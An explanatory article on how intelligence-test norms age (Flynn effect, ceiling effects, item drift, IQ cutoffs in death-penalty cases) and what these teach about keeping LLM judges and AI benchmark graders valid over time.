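# What re-norming and ceiling effects in human testing teach about keeping AI graders valid

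## Norms, ceilings and automatic graders

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests. Much of the field deals with how a test that worked well at release can lose its meaning as the people who take it change. Testing specialists respond by writing harder questions, checking the people who mark the answers, and occasionally re-norming the test, which means giving it to a fresh sample of people and resetting the score scale to the results.

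Developers of AI systems have run into a similar problem. They score their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and software now does much of the grading. Often that software is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. The word "grader" means anything that turns an answer into a score, including an LLM judge, a person, an answer key or a set of software tests. The systems being tested improve quickly, and their developers also replace the graders.

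### From raw scores to an IQ

A raw score is the direct result of marking. It is usually the number of correct answers, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A psychologist can learn very little from a raw score of 62 alone, since it could be a good result on a hard test or a poor one on an easy test. Norms provide context by summarising how a reference sample scored. That sample represents a reference population, the group whose scores define what counts as average.

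Modern intelligence tests express the comparison as a deviation IQ. (The Q is a leftover from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age.) The formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the sample's scores spread around their mean. Say a sample of thirty-year-olds averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A thirty-year-old with 62 points sits 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 88 percent of the reference population.

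*Bias-Variance Trade-Off in Continuous Test Norming* points out that a publisher needs only the distribution of raw scores in the reference population to set norms, and makes no assumption about what the test measures. Nothing in the IQ calculation therefore refers to intelligence, and the same 62 points would yield an IQ of 113.5 against a sample that averaged 53. The date of the sample matters, especially because average performance on these tests rose for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect). In *The GRoNC*, Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) ask test developers, among other questions, whether their norm data are recent enough.

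It is a mistake to confuse the people who take a test with the people whose scores define its scale. A neuropsychologist who suspects a brain disorder tests the patient, but compares the results with those of healthy people of the same age, education and gender. Someone has to choose that comparison group, and a different choice would give the same patient a different score.

The formula above keeps the shape of the raw score distribution, including any irregularities. Many publishers instead convert each raw score to a percentile and read the IQ off a bell curve, which forces the results into the expected shape. Neither method can recover differences that the raw scores don't capture. Most scales allow only a limited range of results, and Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe how this bunches scores at the bottom or the top. Bunching at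 the top is called a ceiling effect. Two people who answer every question correctly get the same IQ, however much their abilities differ.

### Standing in a group, or meeting a standard

An IQ is a norm-referenced score, which gives a person's standing in a group. A criterion-referenced score compares the person with a "fixed standard", in the words of the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the US testing organisation ETS. Lenhard and colleagues give the example of a reading test that a child passes by reading a text aloud within a set time and with no more than a set number of errors. Other children's results don't affect whether the child passes, so every child in a class can pass, but they can't all score above the class median.

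When a population gets better at something, old norms overstate how well everyone who takes the test compares with other people today. A fixed standard such as "reads this page in two minutes with three errors at most" keeps its meaning as long as the page and the marking stay the same.

In practice, people mix fixed standards with norm-referenced scores. Lenhard and colleagues note that many countries largely restrict support for children with intellectual disabilities to those with an IQ below 70. This cutoff is a fixed number on a norm-referenced scale, so the level of performance it corresponds to shifts whenever the publisher re-norms the test.

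### A grader can be consistent and wrong

Reliability is the consistency of scores from one occasion to the next when the test taker's knowledge has not changed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusions someone wants to draw from the scores. ETS adds that no single statistic can measure validity, and that scores can be highly valid for one purpose and much less valid for another. Random error, such as a lucky guess or a distracted marker, lowers reliability. Systematic error damages validity, and because it pushes scores the same way each time, repeating the measurement does not expose it.

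*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects an interpretation from earlier versions of the same study. Three language models, acting as a planner, a booking agent and an advisor, worked together on a travel plan. Rodrigues had planted a wrong destination in the booking agent's instructions. An LLM judge then received six true facts about the trip, along with one agent's output, and listed every fact that the output contradicted. The share of contradicted facts served as the rate of hallucination, the usual term for false statements by a language model. When every agent could read its teammates' full messages, the rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues at first interpreted the increase as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others.

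The error mostly had not spread. A planner that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" had caught the mistake, but under the judge's instructions the sentence still counted as a contradiction because it mentioned the wrong city. Rodrigues had three judges from different vendors relabel 1,832 saved outputs, separating what an output asserted from what it only reported as someone else's claim. The new judges reproduced most of the original effect (an increase of 0.200) when every mention counted, but when only assertions counted, the difference was −0.021, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 50 teammate outputs most exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it.

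Some doubt remains because the new labels also come from language models, and human labels for a sample of the outputs are still pending. In later trials, the sign of the small remaining effect depended on whether both judges had to agree or one was enough. The original judge was not erratic, since three capable judges largely agreed with it once Rodrigues scored their labels by its rule. But that rule did not match what Rodrigues wanted to measure.

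A grader's stability reveals little about its validity, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study asked seven LLM judges to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the substance, for instance by deleting a hedge or widening the population the claim covered, and human annotators determined which way the correct verdict should move. At a setting where the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the stylistic edits, they changed it on only 31.9 percent of the substantive ones. As Chen and colleagues remark, a thermometer stuck at one reading would score perfectly on the first measure. The 31.9 percent figure applies to one narrow kind of judgement and should not be taken as a general error rate.

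### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Norms describe test takers and have nothing to say about individual questions. Item response theory covers both. It is a family of statistical models that predict the answer to each question (an "item") from the test taker's ability and a few properties of the question. The simplest member, the Rasch model, uses one property only, the question's difficulty. With ability written as θ and difficulty as b, the chance of a correct answer is

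P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a test taker with ability 1.5 answers a question of difficulty 0.5, the difference is 1, so the chance of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. More detailed models add a number for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test takers, and another for the chance that someone with no knowledge answers correctly.

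The ceiling effect is visible where the curve flattens near the top. At an advantage of 5, the chance of success is already 99.3 percent, so a more able test taker has almost nothing left to gain on that question. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when its best models have reached this region and researchers can no longer reliably tell them apart by their scores.

The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. If the success rate on a question rises from 50 to 73 percent between two dates, the test takers may have gained one unit of ability, or the question may have become one unit easier for them. The data fit both explanations equally well. Choosing between them requires something known not to have changed, such as the difficulty of a particular question.

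### How an AI benchmark gets its scores

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional procedure, in which evaluators assemble a set of tasks, have people label the right answers, run the model on the tasks and compute a fixed measure such as the percentage correct. An answer key is enough when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or a number. For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of software tests that run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. Keys and tests are very consistent graders, but they can still be wrong. A key can contain a mistake, and tests can pass code with a bug they never trigger or fail a correct solution that takes an unforeseen form.

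Developers use LLM judges to grade summaries, essays and advice, which have no single right answer. The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer to be marked, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. The judge returns a verdict and, if asked, an explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may lack the correct information. An LLM judge normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next unless the developer turns this randomness off.

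The judge either rates a single answer or picks the better of two answers to the same question, with or without the option of a tie. For rating, the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) calls for a number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. Pairwise choices are common where developers collect preferences. Ratings suit work that needs an absolute verdict. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, a judge awards partial credit to a student's mathematical solution by comparing it with a reference answer.

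The two forms correspond roughly to the two kinds of test score. A model's win rate in pairwise comparisons is effectively norm-referenced, because it depends on the opponents much as an IQ depends on the reference sample. A rating resembles a criterion-referenced score, but the resemblance can mislead. A prompt that asks for a number from 1 to 10 for "clarity" doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, so that distinction is left to the judge model. Developers can state more of the standard by adding a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists rubrics among the additions that can improve a judge. But a rubric doesn't fully determine the standard a judge applies. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, cite evidence that language models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion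 in place of the one in the prompt.

Researchers add to the problem by changing the instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how several papers had used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later studies with LLM judges used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or pairwise choices, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency.

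### Four things that can age

Suppose a company's assistant averaged 6.8 out of 10 on a benchmark in March, and its successor averaged 7.4 in September. At least four things could have changed between the two tests.

The questions may have entered the successor's training data since they were written, a problem researchers call contamination. If so, the model may be reproducing remembered answers. In Rasch terms, the questions would have become easier for it while its ability stayed the same.

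If the company reports a model's standing instead of an average, the norms may be out of date. "Better than 80 percent of models" is a weaker claim in September when the comparison group dates from March, because the norms record how that group scored and newer models score differently.

The population tested may have changed, and a stronger assistant is the change the company hopes to detect. A human population changes over years and generations, but a model can change between one run and the next, sometimes without anyone noticing. Rodrigues, for example, called the travel agents' models through aliases that did not record an exact version.

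Finally, the grader may have changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines this possibility using judges of different sizes from the Qwen3 model family and successive releases from the MiniMax family. The researchers did not control what changed between MiniMax releases, so a difference between two of them is hard to trace to any one cause. An unchanged judge can also become inadequate once the answers are better than it can assess.

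Several of these changes can happen at once, and the rise of 0.6 points looks the same whichever of them caused it, but they need different repairs. A new reference sample doesn't fix leaked questions, and harder questions don't correct a judge that has started giving higher scores for the same quality of work. Whoever runs the benchmark has to find out which of the four things changed before choosing a repair.

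## How intelligence test norms go out of date

Each new set of IQ norms resets the average to 100, so a rise in performance shows up only when someone compares one set of norms with another. In 1984, the political scientist James Flynn did this for American tests and found that performance had been rising since 1932. He followed with data from 14 nations in 1987, and the rise is now called the Flynn effect.

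### One group of people, two IQs

The 1984 method needs people who have taken both an old and a new version of a test. Their ability hardly changes in the few weeks between sessions, so the two IQs should agree. Flynn (2009), in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV*, gives an example from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). The publisher gave 80 people aged 35 to 44 both the original WAIS, with norms from 1953–54, and its successor, with norms from 1978. They averaged 111.3 on the old test and 103.8 on the new one. Flynn attributes the 7.5-point difference to the norms. The 1978 reference sample had performed better than the 1953–54 sample, so the same performance earned a lower IQ on the new test. Over 24.5 years, the difference comes to 0.31 points a year, or about 3 points a decade.

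Practice can distort such a comparison because people tend to do better on their second test, so publishers now have some of the group take the old version first and the rest take the new one first. Changes in content are harder to deal with. An IQ test consists of subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and block puzzles, and a new edition often drops some and adds others. For two later pairs of WAIS editions, Flynn therefore computed both IQs from the same 11 subtests.

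The other way to detect the rise, which Flynn used in 1987, is to give an unchanged test to successive generations. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, point out that comparing test versions can pick up quirks of the tests, while comparing generations can pick up changes in who took part and how the researchers collected the data. They used both approaches on one sample, from the Louisville Twin Study. It followed 1,187 twins in Kentucky between the ages of 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999, and used three successive editions of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC). Children born later had higher scores, and scores fell whenever the study switched to a newer edition. Neither weakness alone easily explains both results. The norms go out of date whether the later children were more intelligent or only better at this kind of test.

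### Three points a decade, or fewer

American psychologists usually put the rise in IQ scores at 3 points a decade, or 0.3 a year. Flynn's 2009 paper lists 14 comparisons between pairs of tests. The average gain is 0.311 points a year, but the results range from a loss of 0.117 to a gain of 0.917. He attributes the extreme values to pairs whose norms were no more than seven years apart. A two-point error in a comparison changes the annual rate by 0.33 points if the norms are six years apart, and by half as much if they are twelve years apart. The four pairs that compared a Wechsler test with its own successor showed an average gain of 0.299 points a year.

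Larger collections of studies give somewhat lower figures. *The Flynn Effect* (Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues, 2014) pooled 285 studies of about 14,000 people who had taken two tests with different norms. The average gain was 2.31 points a decade (95 percent confidence interval 1.99 to 2.64), but it was 2.93 for modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, which matter most in practice. Among those tests, the order of testing and the type of sample explained some of the variation between studies, while age and ability level did not. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) is a meta-analysis covering almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. The estimated gain in full-scale IQ was 2.8 points a decade. Reasoning with unfamiliar material rose about twice as fast (4.1 points) as the use of acquired knowledge (2.1 points), and the gains had become smaller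 in recent decades.

A single average is only useful for correcting scores if the gain is about the same for everyone. Platt, Keyes and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages*, using data from 10,073 American adolescents aged 13 to 18. Between 2001 and 2004, each had taken the nonverbal part of the Kaufman Brief Intelligence Test, a short reasoning test. The researchers scored every answer sheet twice, once against norms from 1988–89 and once against new norms that the test's developer made from these same adolescents. Because both scores came from the same answers, neither practice nor changes to the questions could affect the difference between them.

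Overall, IQ scores barely rose (0.09 points a decade), but they rose by 2.3 points a decade among 13-year-olds and fell by 1.6 among 18-year-olds. The differences by ability were larger. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among adolescents with IQs of 130 or more and fell by 4.9 among those with IQs of 70 or below.

The loss at the bottom is somewhat doubtful. On the old norms, 949 of the adolescents (9.4 percent of the unweighted sample) scored 70 or below, compared with the 2.3 percent expected from a bell curve. A real decline among the weakest adolescents could explain the excess, but a poor estimate of the low end in 1989 could too. The reference sample that year contained only 509 people of these ages, and about a dozen of them would have scored below 70. The developer pooled data across all ages, which helped make the norms more stable. Still, the confidence interval around the loss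 (4.8 to 4.9 points) is very narrow because the later sample was large, and it ignores the uncertainty in the old norms. Trahan and colleagues had already warned that odd results at low ability might be artefacts. Platt and colleagues note that they used a screening test of a single ability, and they do not recommend correcting scores differently at different ability levels.

### Slowing and reversal

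The best evidence that the rise in scores can reverse comes from Norway, Denmark and Finland, where very large samples of young men have shown falling scores since the end of the twentieth century. Platt and colleagues consider the evidence from several other countries weaker. In France, for instance, it rests on two groups of 79 adults.

Trends can also differ between subtests of the same test. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) followed the scores of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Scores rose on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007. Only three subtests had data up to 2016, and on one of those, verbal analogies, scores fell by 0.30 points a year while the other two still rose. About 200 people in selected occupations can't represent a whole country, but their scores show that a gain on one subtest doesn't reliably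 predict a gain on another.

The newest American estimate comes from *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024). The WAIS-5 replaced the WAIS-IV in 2024. Its publisher had tested 186 people aged 16 to 90 on both editions, and 98 sixteen-year-olds on the WAIS-5 and the current children's test. The gain in both comparisons was 1.2 points a decade, well under half the usual figure.

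The exact agreement is partly luck. Scores on the two adult tests correlated at 0.92, so if both have a standard deviation of 15, the differences between a person's two scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points. With 186 people and some 15 years between the norms, the margin of error is roughly 0.6 points a decade. For the sixteen-year-olds, it is about 1.5. The adult result is therefore hard to reconcile with 3 points a decade, while the result from the smaller comparison, of sixteen-year-olds, is nearly consistent with it. Both margins would be wider if they included the sampling error in the norms themselves.

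There are other reasons for caution. The WAIS-5 computes its main IQ from seven subtests, while the WAIS-IV used ten. Winter and colleagues compared the published IQs despite this difference, whereas Flynn had held the subtests constant. The pandemic also occurred between the two sets of norms. Winter and colleagues stress that their results don't extend to children under 16.

### How a publisher makes new norms

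For the WAIS-5, the publisher tested 2,020 people between February 2023 and January 2024. It recruited 180 people for each age band up to 69 and 100 for each band from 70 to 90, closely matching census figures for sex, ethnicity, education and region. The publisher resets the scale for each age group using that group's scores in this sample. Psychologists can then see how far scores will fall when they switch editions by comparing the same people's scores on the old and new tests.

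The low end of the scale is the hardest to norm accurately, because an age band of 180 people will contain only about four who belong below 70. Publishers compensate by smoothing the norms across neighbouring ages, but new norms can still be inaccurate from the start. Flynn argues that the WAIS-III, with norms from 1995, gave IQs about 1.65 points too high when it was published. He estimated this from how far five comparisons involving the WAIS-III departed from a steady gain of 0.3 points a year, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the gain was steady.

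Publishers used to revise intelligence tests rarely. The children's test of 1949 and the first adult scale each went about 25 years without revision. Winter and colleagues report that the usual interval is now 10 to 15 years, largely because psychologists learned of the Flynn effect and demanded newer norms. The WAIS-5 took 16 years because of the pandemic.

### Generations inside the age norms

Test publishers test all ages at about the same time, because waiting for one group of children to grow up would take decades. The 15-year-olds in a reference sample were therefore born eight years before the 7-year-olds. If each generation does better than the last, the difference in scores between the two age groups reflects both age and year of birth.

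A girl who is 7 when the publisher collects the norms, and exactly average for her generation, scores 100. Eight years later she takes the same edition again and is still exactly average for her generation, but the norms for 15-year-olds come from people born eight years before her. If scores rise by 0.3 points a year, her generation outscores those people by an average of 2.4 points, so her IQ is now 102.4. A researcher evaluating a school programme over those eight years could easily credit the programme with the extra points.

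O'Keefe and Rodgers (2020), in *The Flynn Effect Can Become Embedded in Tests*, build on earlier work by Mingroni on this problem. It does no harm when the norms are first published, because each person is compared with people of the same age and generation. It matters when someone uses norms collected at a single time to infer how people change over a lifetime. In adults, the bias makes ageing look worse than it is, because the 70-year-olds in the sample differ from the 30-year-olds in generation as well as age.

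Re-norming a test doesn't fully solve the problem for a long study, because switching to the new edition midway abruptly lowers scores. Giangrande and colleagues accounted for both outdated norms and the change of edition by including each child's date of birth, and the edition taken at each age, in their model of the child's growth.

### What a few points do at a cutoff

Suppose a woman scores 73 on a test with 20-year-old norms, and the cutoff for a diagnosis or service is 70. Subtracting the assumed rise in average scores over those 20 years gives her score relative to people today.

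| Source of the rate | Points per decade | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Customary US correction | 3.0 | 67.0 |
| *One Century of Global IQ Gains* | 2.8 | 67.4 |
| Trahan and colleagues | 2.31 | 68.4 |
| Winter and colleagues | 1.2 | 70.6 |

She falls below the cutoff if the norms go out of date by more than 1.5 points a decade. The whole confidence interval from Trahan and colleagues is above that rate, but the newest estimate is below it. Her classification therefore depends on a disagreement of a point or two per decade, which would hardly matter for someone near the middle of the scale.

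The effect is larger across a whole population. With fresh norms, a cutoff of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3 percent of people score lower. Once the population has drifted up by 6 points, its average on those norms is 106, so the cutoff is 2.4 standard deviations below the average and only about 0.8 percent of people score under it. When the publisher re-norms the test, the share returns to 2.3 percent. In a population of one million, the group below 70 immediately grows from about 8,000 to about 23,000, though no one's abilities have changed. A programme for gifted children with a cutoff of 130 would have been admitting 5.5 percent of children and would go back to admitting 2.3 percent.

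Flynn calculated that American children gained 7.63 points on the Wechsler children's test between the norms of 1947–48 and those of 1972. If the gain was uniform, the share of children scoring below 70 on the old norms had fallen from one in 44 to about one in 165 by 1972. The revised edition of 1974 restored the original share, which nearly quadrupled the number of children scoring below 70.

Flynn gives a reason to doubt that children's need for help fell along with the number of low scores. Between 1989 and 2002, American schoolchildren gained over 4 points on the Wechsler test but, at best, nothing on the Vineland scales, which measure how well people cope with everyday life. However, this evidence covers a later period than the one in which the share of children with low scores shrank most.

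A new edition of a test affects students one at a time, as schools test or retest them. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) studied records of nearly 9,000 students from nine US school systems between 1989 and 1995, when schools were moving from the children's test with 1972 norms to the one with 1989 norms. Students near the cutoff for intellectual disability lost an average of 5.6 points when schools retested them on the new edition, close to the 5.1 points that a rise of 0.3 points a year would predict over 17 years. They were also more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than classmates whom schools retested on the old edition.

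This result conflicts with the pattern that Platt and colleagues found. If the weakest test takers had been falling behind, new norms would have raised their scores and fewer of them would have qualified. Both studies are large, but Kanaya and colleagues used a full intelligence test and schools' actual decisions. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to a cutoff near 70 on a Wechsler test, though the retested students were not a random sample of the country.

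Old norms can also cause someone to lose a diagnosis. American schools must re-evaluate students in special education at least every three years, and at 16 a student may move from the children's test to the adult one. Winter and colleagues warn that if the adult test has older norms, the student's IQ score can rise enough to change the recorded diagnosis from intellectual disability to learning disability. Government support in adulthood may depend on that classification.

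### Correcting scores in death penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It left the states to decide who qualifies, and many use an IQ of about 70 or below as one criterion, alongside serious difficulties in everyday life that began before adulthood. The age of a test's norms can therefore determine whether a defendant is eligible for execution.

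Flynn illustrates this with imaginary identical twins, both convicted of a capital crime. At school in 1975, one scored 67 on the newly revised children's test, which had norms from 1972. The other scored 74.35 at a school still using the original test, which had norms from 1947–48. Only the first twin's score is low enough to spare him execution. Flynn's correction deducts 0.3 points for every year between the norming and the test. This lowers the first score by 0.9 points and the second by 8.25, making both 66.1.

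Prosecutors have resisted the correction. Flynn wrote his 2009 paper in reply to a motion in a Virginia case, *Winston v. Kelly*, to exclude a psychologist's adjusted scores as unreliable evidence. The motion cited Flynn's own comparisons, in which the rates ranged from a small loss to almost a full point a year, and argued that they hardly justified a formula with a decimal place. Flynn compared this to trusting a town clock that everyone knows is an hour slow because the witnesses' watches differ by a few minutes. He acknowledged that adjusted scores are uncertain but argued that leaving scores unadjusted guarantees an error.

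The analogy is persuasive as long as the size and direction of the error are roughly known. The correction concerns the comparison group, so it doesn't require the defendant to have gained anything, but it does require people near the bottom of the scale to have gained about as much as everyone else. The findings of Platt and colleagues would therefore matter a great deal if other researchers confirmed them. In their study, the old norms gave people of low ability scores that were too low, and Flynn's deduction would have made the error worse.

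Professional bodies have largely sided with Flynn. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends deducting 0.3 points a year when a diagnosis rests on a test with aged norms, and the main American psychiatric manual tells clinicians to take the Flynn effect into account. Winter and colleagues write that courts have typically applied it in such cases, but they ask whether the 0.3 figure should stand, because their own estimate is lower. By the end of the WAIS-IV's run, its scores would have been almost 5 points too high at the customary rate, but less than 2 points too high at theirs. Flynn conceded in 2009 that no one could yet be sure how fast the WAIS-IV norms would age, and proposed assuming the old rate until American data showed otherwise. The WAIS-5 comparison provides such data, but it gives no reason to revise the correction for tests from the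 1970s or 1980s, which rests on comparisons from those decades.

Random error in a single test is a separate problem from outdated norms. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court addressed it by striking down a rigid cutoff at 70, because an IQ score is best read as a range. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), a defendant who scores 75 or below must be able to present evidence of difficulties in everyday life. The exact score therefore matters less, but old norms can still put someone above 75. For example, a score of 78 on norms 20 years old becomes 72 with the customary correction.

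The Court had a chance to say more in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for a 1997 murder. Smith had five IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, and Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires an IQ of 70 or below. A federal court called it a "close case", considered his everyday functioning along with the scores, and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts may weigh several IQ scores together, but on May 21, 2026, it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without answering the question. The lower court's ruling stands, which effectively spares Smith from execution, the Washington Examiner reported in *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026).

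Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, wrote that the parties accepted that no single method was mandatory, and that the lower courts had never examined the methods Alabama now proposed. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have let courts calculate a composite score, take the median, or rely on an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He also argued that a person's higher scores are probably more accurate, because anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a score, while there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence. Only Justice Thomas joined that part of the dissent.

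Old norms are such a reason, because they raise every score from the same edition, and combining the scores doesn't remove an error they share. The Court had made a similar point in *Hall*, observing that a flawed test can repeatedly give the same wrong result. Smith's case was about how to combine scores, not whether to correct them first, but the decision to correct can matter more. Smith's median score is 74. At the customary rate of correction, norms about 13 years old would account for the four points between 74 and 70. At the rate Winter and colleagues found, the norms would have to be 33 years old.

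## Telling a real gain from a change in the test

Re-norming updates an IQ scale whether people have become more intelligent or only better at IQ tests. A school board that wants to know whether teaching has improved needs to tell the two apart, and so does a company comparing its new model with the last one.

Suppose the average score on a vocabulary test rises over twenty years. People may know more words. But the test contains only a few dozen words, and some may have become common while people's vocabularies stayed the same size. Teachers may also have obtained the test and taught its words. Any of these would raise the average score, but only a larger vocabulary would be a gain in ability.

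### When scores from two periods are comparable

Scores from two periods are comparable if people of equal ability can expect equal scores in both. This condition is called measurement invariance. With X for the score, θ for ability and g for the group or period, it is

E(X | θ, g) = E(X | θ)

where E stands for the expected value and the bar means "given". The condition allows one generation to outscore another, provided that the whole difference comes from ability. A stricter version requires the full spread of scores at each level of ability to match, as well as the average.

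No one can observe ability directly, so researchers look for signs of a violation in the pattern of scores. For a test made up of several subtests, they usually rely on confirmatory factor analysis, which models each subtest score as

X = τ + λθ + ε

The loading λ is how many points the score rises per unit of ability θ. The intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero, and ε covers chance and any skill specific to that subtest. Researchers fit the model to both generations at once and make it stricter in steps. They first require only that the same subtests reflect the same abilities in both generations, then that the loadings are equal, then the intercepts, and finally the variances of ε. If a step makes the fit clearly worse, the part of the test it constrained works differently in the two generations.

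Comparing average ability across generations requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings. Wicherts and Dolan (2010) wrote *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* to correct many researchers' belief that equal loadings are enough. If a subtest has a loading of 3 in both generations but its intercept rises from 10 to 12, someone with an ability of 1 can expect to score 13 points in the first generation and 15 in the second. Comparing the two averages would make those two extra points look like a gain in ability.

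If the loadings and intercepts stay the same, a rise in ability must raise the average score on each subtest in proportion to its loading. If average ability rises by half a unit, three subtests with loadings of 4, 3 and 2 should gain 2, 1.5 and 1 points. If the third subtest gains five points while the others hardly move, no single change in ability can account for the result.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, applied this analysis to five pairs of generations from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. Invariance failed in all five, so the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. People may still have improved at something, since getting better at a skill that only one subtest requires can also raise a score.

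Changes to the test can't explain every such failure. The Norwegian armed forces have given young men the same test since 1954, and its scores are part of the evidence that the Flynn effect has reversed. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise up to 1993 came mostly from the part in which the men complete a pattern of figures, while the later fall came mostly from word similarities and mathematics. They could not attribute either trend to a change in general ability.

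Other declines remain after the check. Oberleiter, Patzl and Fries analysed figural reasoning tasks that satisfied measurement invariance, using three representative samples totalling 19,474 German secondary school students. Performance fell by about 5 IQ points a decade between 2012 and 2022. The result covers only one kind of reasoning, but changes in how the questions worked are unlikely to explain it.

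### Finding the question that changed

Factor analysis can point to a subtest that has changed, and psychologists then look for the individual questions responsible. Item drift is a change over time in how hard a question is for test takers of the same ability. The equivalent difference between groups is called differential item functioning, or DIF. The search for either one usually follows the same procedure:

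1. Estimate each person's ability from the whole test.
2. Match people from the two cohorts who have the same estimated ability.
3. Compare the matched people's success rates on each question.
4. Set aside the questions on which they differ, estimate ability again from the rest, and repeat until the list stops changing.

The last step is necessary because a drifting question distorts the ability estimates used for the matching. Imagine a test of ten questions that all start with a difficulty of 0. One person from an older cohort and one from a newer cohort take it, both of average ability (θ = 0). Before the newer cohort takes the test, a television programme makes one of the questions familiar, and its difficulty drops to −2.

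| | Older cohort | Newer cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on nine ordinary questions | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Expected score on the familiar question | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Expected total | 5.00 | 5.38 |

A psychologist who assumed that all ten questions were as hard as before would conclude from the new total that ability had risen by 0.15 units. If one unit equals one standard deviation, that is 2.3 IQ points, about what the Flynn effect adds in a decade by some estimates. But the whole gain comes from one question. The psychologist could detect this by matching people on their scores on the other nine, because equally able people now answer the tenth correctly 88 percent of the time instead of 50.

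The method only finds questions whose difficulty has changed relative to the others. If nine of the ten questions had become familiar, it would probably flag the tenth, and if all ten had become easier by the same amount, it would flag nothing. Only evidence from outside the test can rule out a uniform drop in difficulty.

Item drift explains much of an apparent fall in French intelligence. According to Thompson (2015), Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn concluded that French IQs had fallen by 3.8 points in about a decade, based on 79 adults who had taken both the 1999 edition of the Wechsler adult test and its successor in 2008–09. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the data and found a significant decline only on subtests of cultural knowledge. A second sample showed the same pattern.

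They then searched the five declining subtests for drift. About a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for recent test takers than for equally able people in the 1999 reference sample. The more a subtest depended on cultural knowledge, the more its scores declined, with a correlation of 0.95. Recent test takers knew fewer of the tested facts, but we can't tell from a list chosen in the 1990s whether they have learned other facts instead. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence of a decline in general knowledge, and weaker still of a decline in intelligence.

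Drift can also hide a gain. *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time* compares questions that appeared in the French editions of 1989, 1999 and 2009. More than half had drifted, mostly by small amounts. Verbal questions tended to become harder, while block puzzles and pattern completion became easier. These changes masked a rise in performance between 1989 and 2009. The analysis had to leave out the questions the publisher dropped between editions, and a publisher may drop questions because they have become too easy or too hard.

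### When every state was above average

Old norms and teaching to the test could both have raised scores in US schools in the 1980s. Cannell, a physician, surveyed all 50 states through an advocacy group and reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (1987) that no state scored below the national norm on any of the six main commercial tests for elementary schools. Of the 3,503 school districts with results, 82 percent were above average.

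This is mathematically possible because the "average" came from pupils tested years earlier. Education Week (1988) reported that when the Southern Regional Education Board, an association of states, published similar findings, test publishers responded that pupils had improved since that earlier testing. Cannell instead blamed norms that were wrong from the start and teachers who taught the same test questions year after year.

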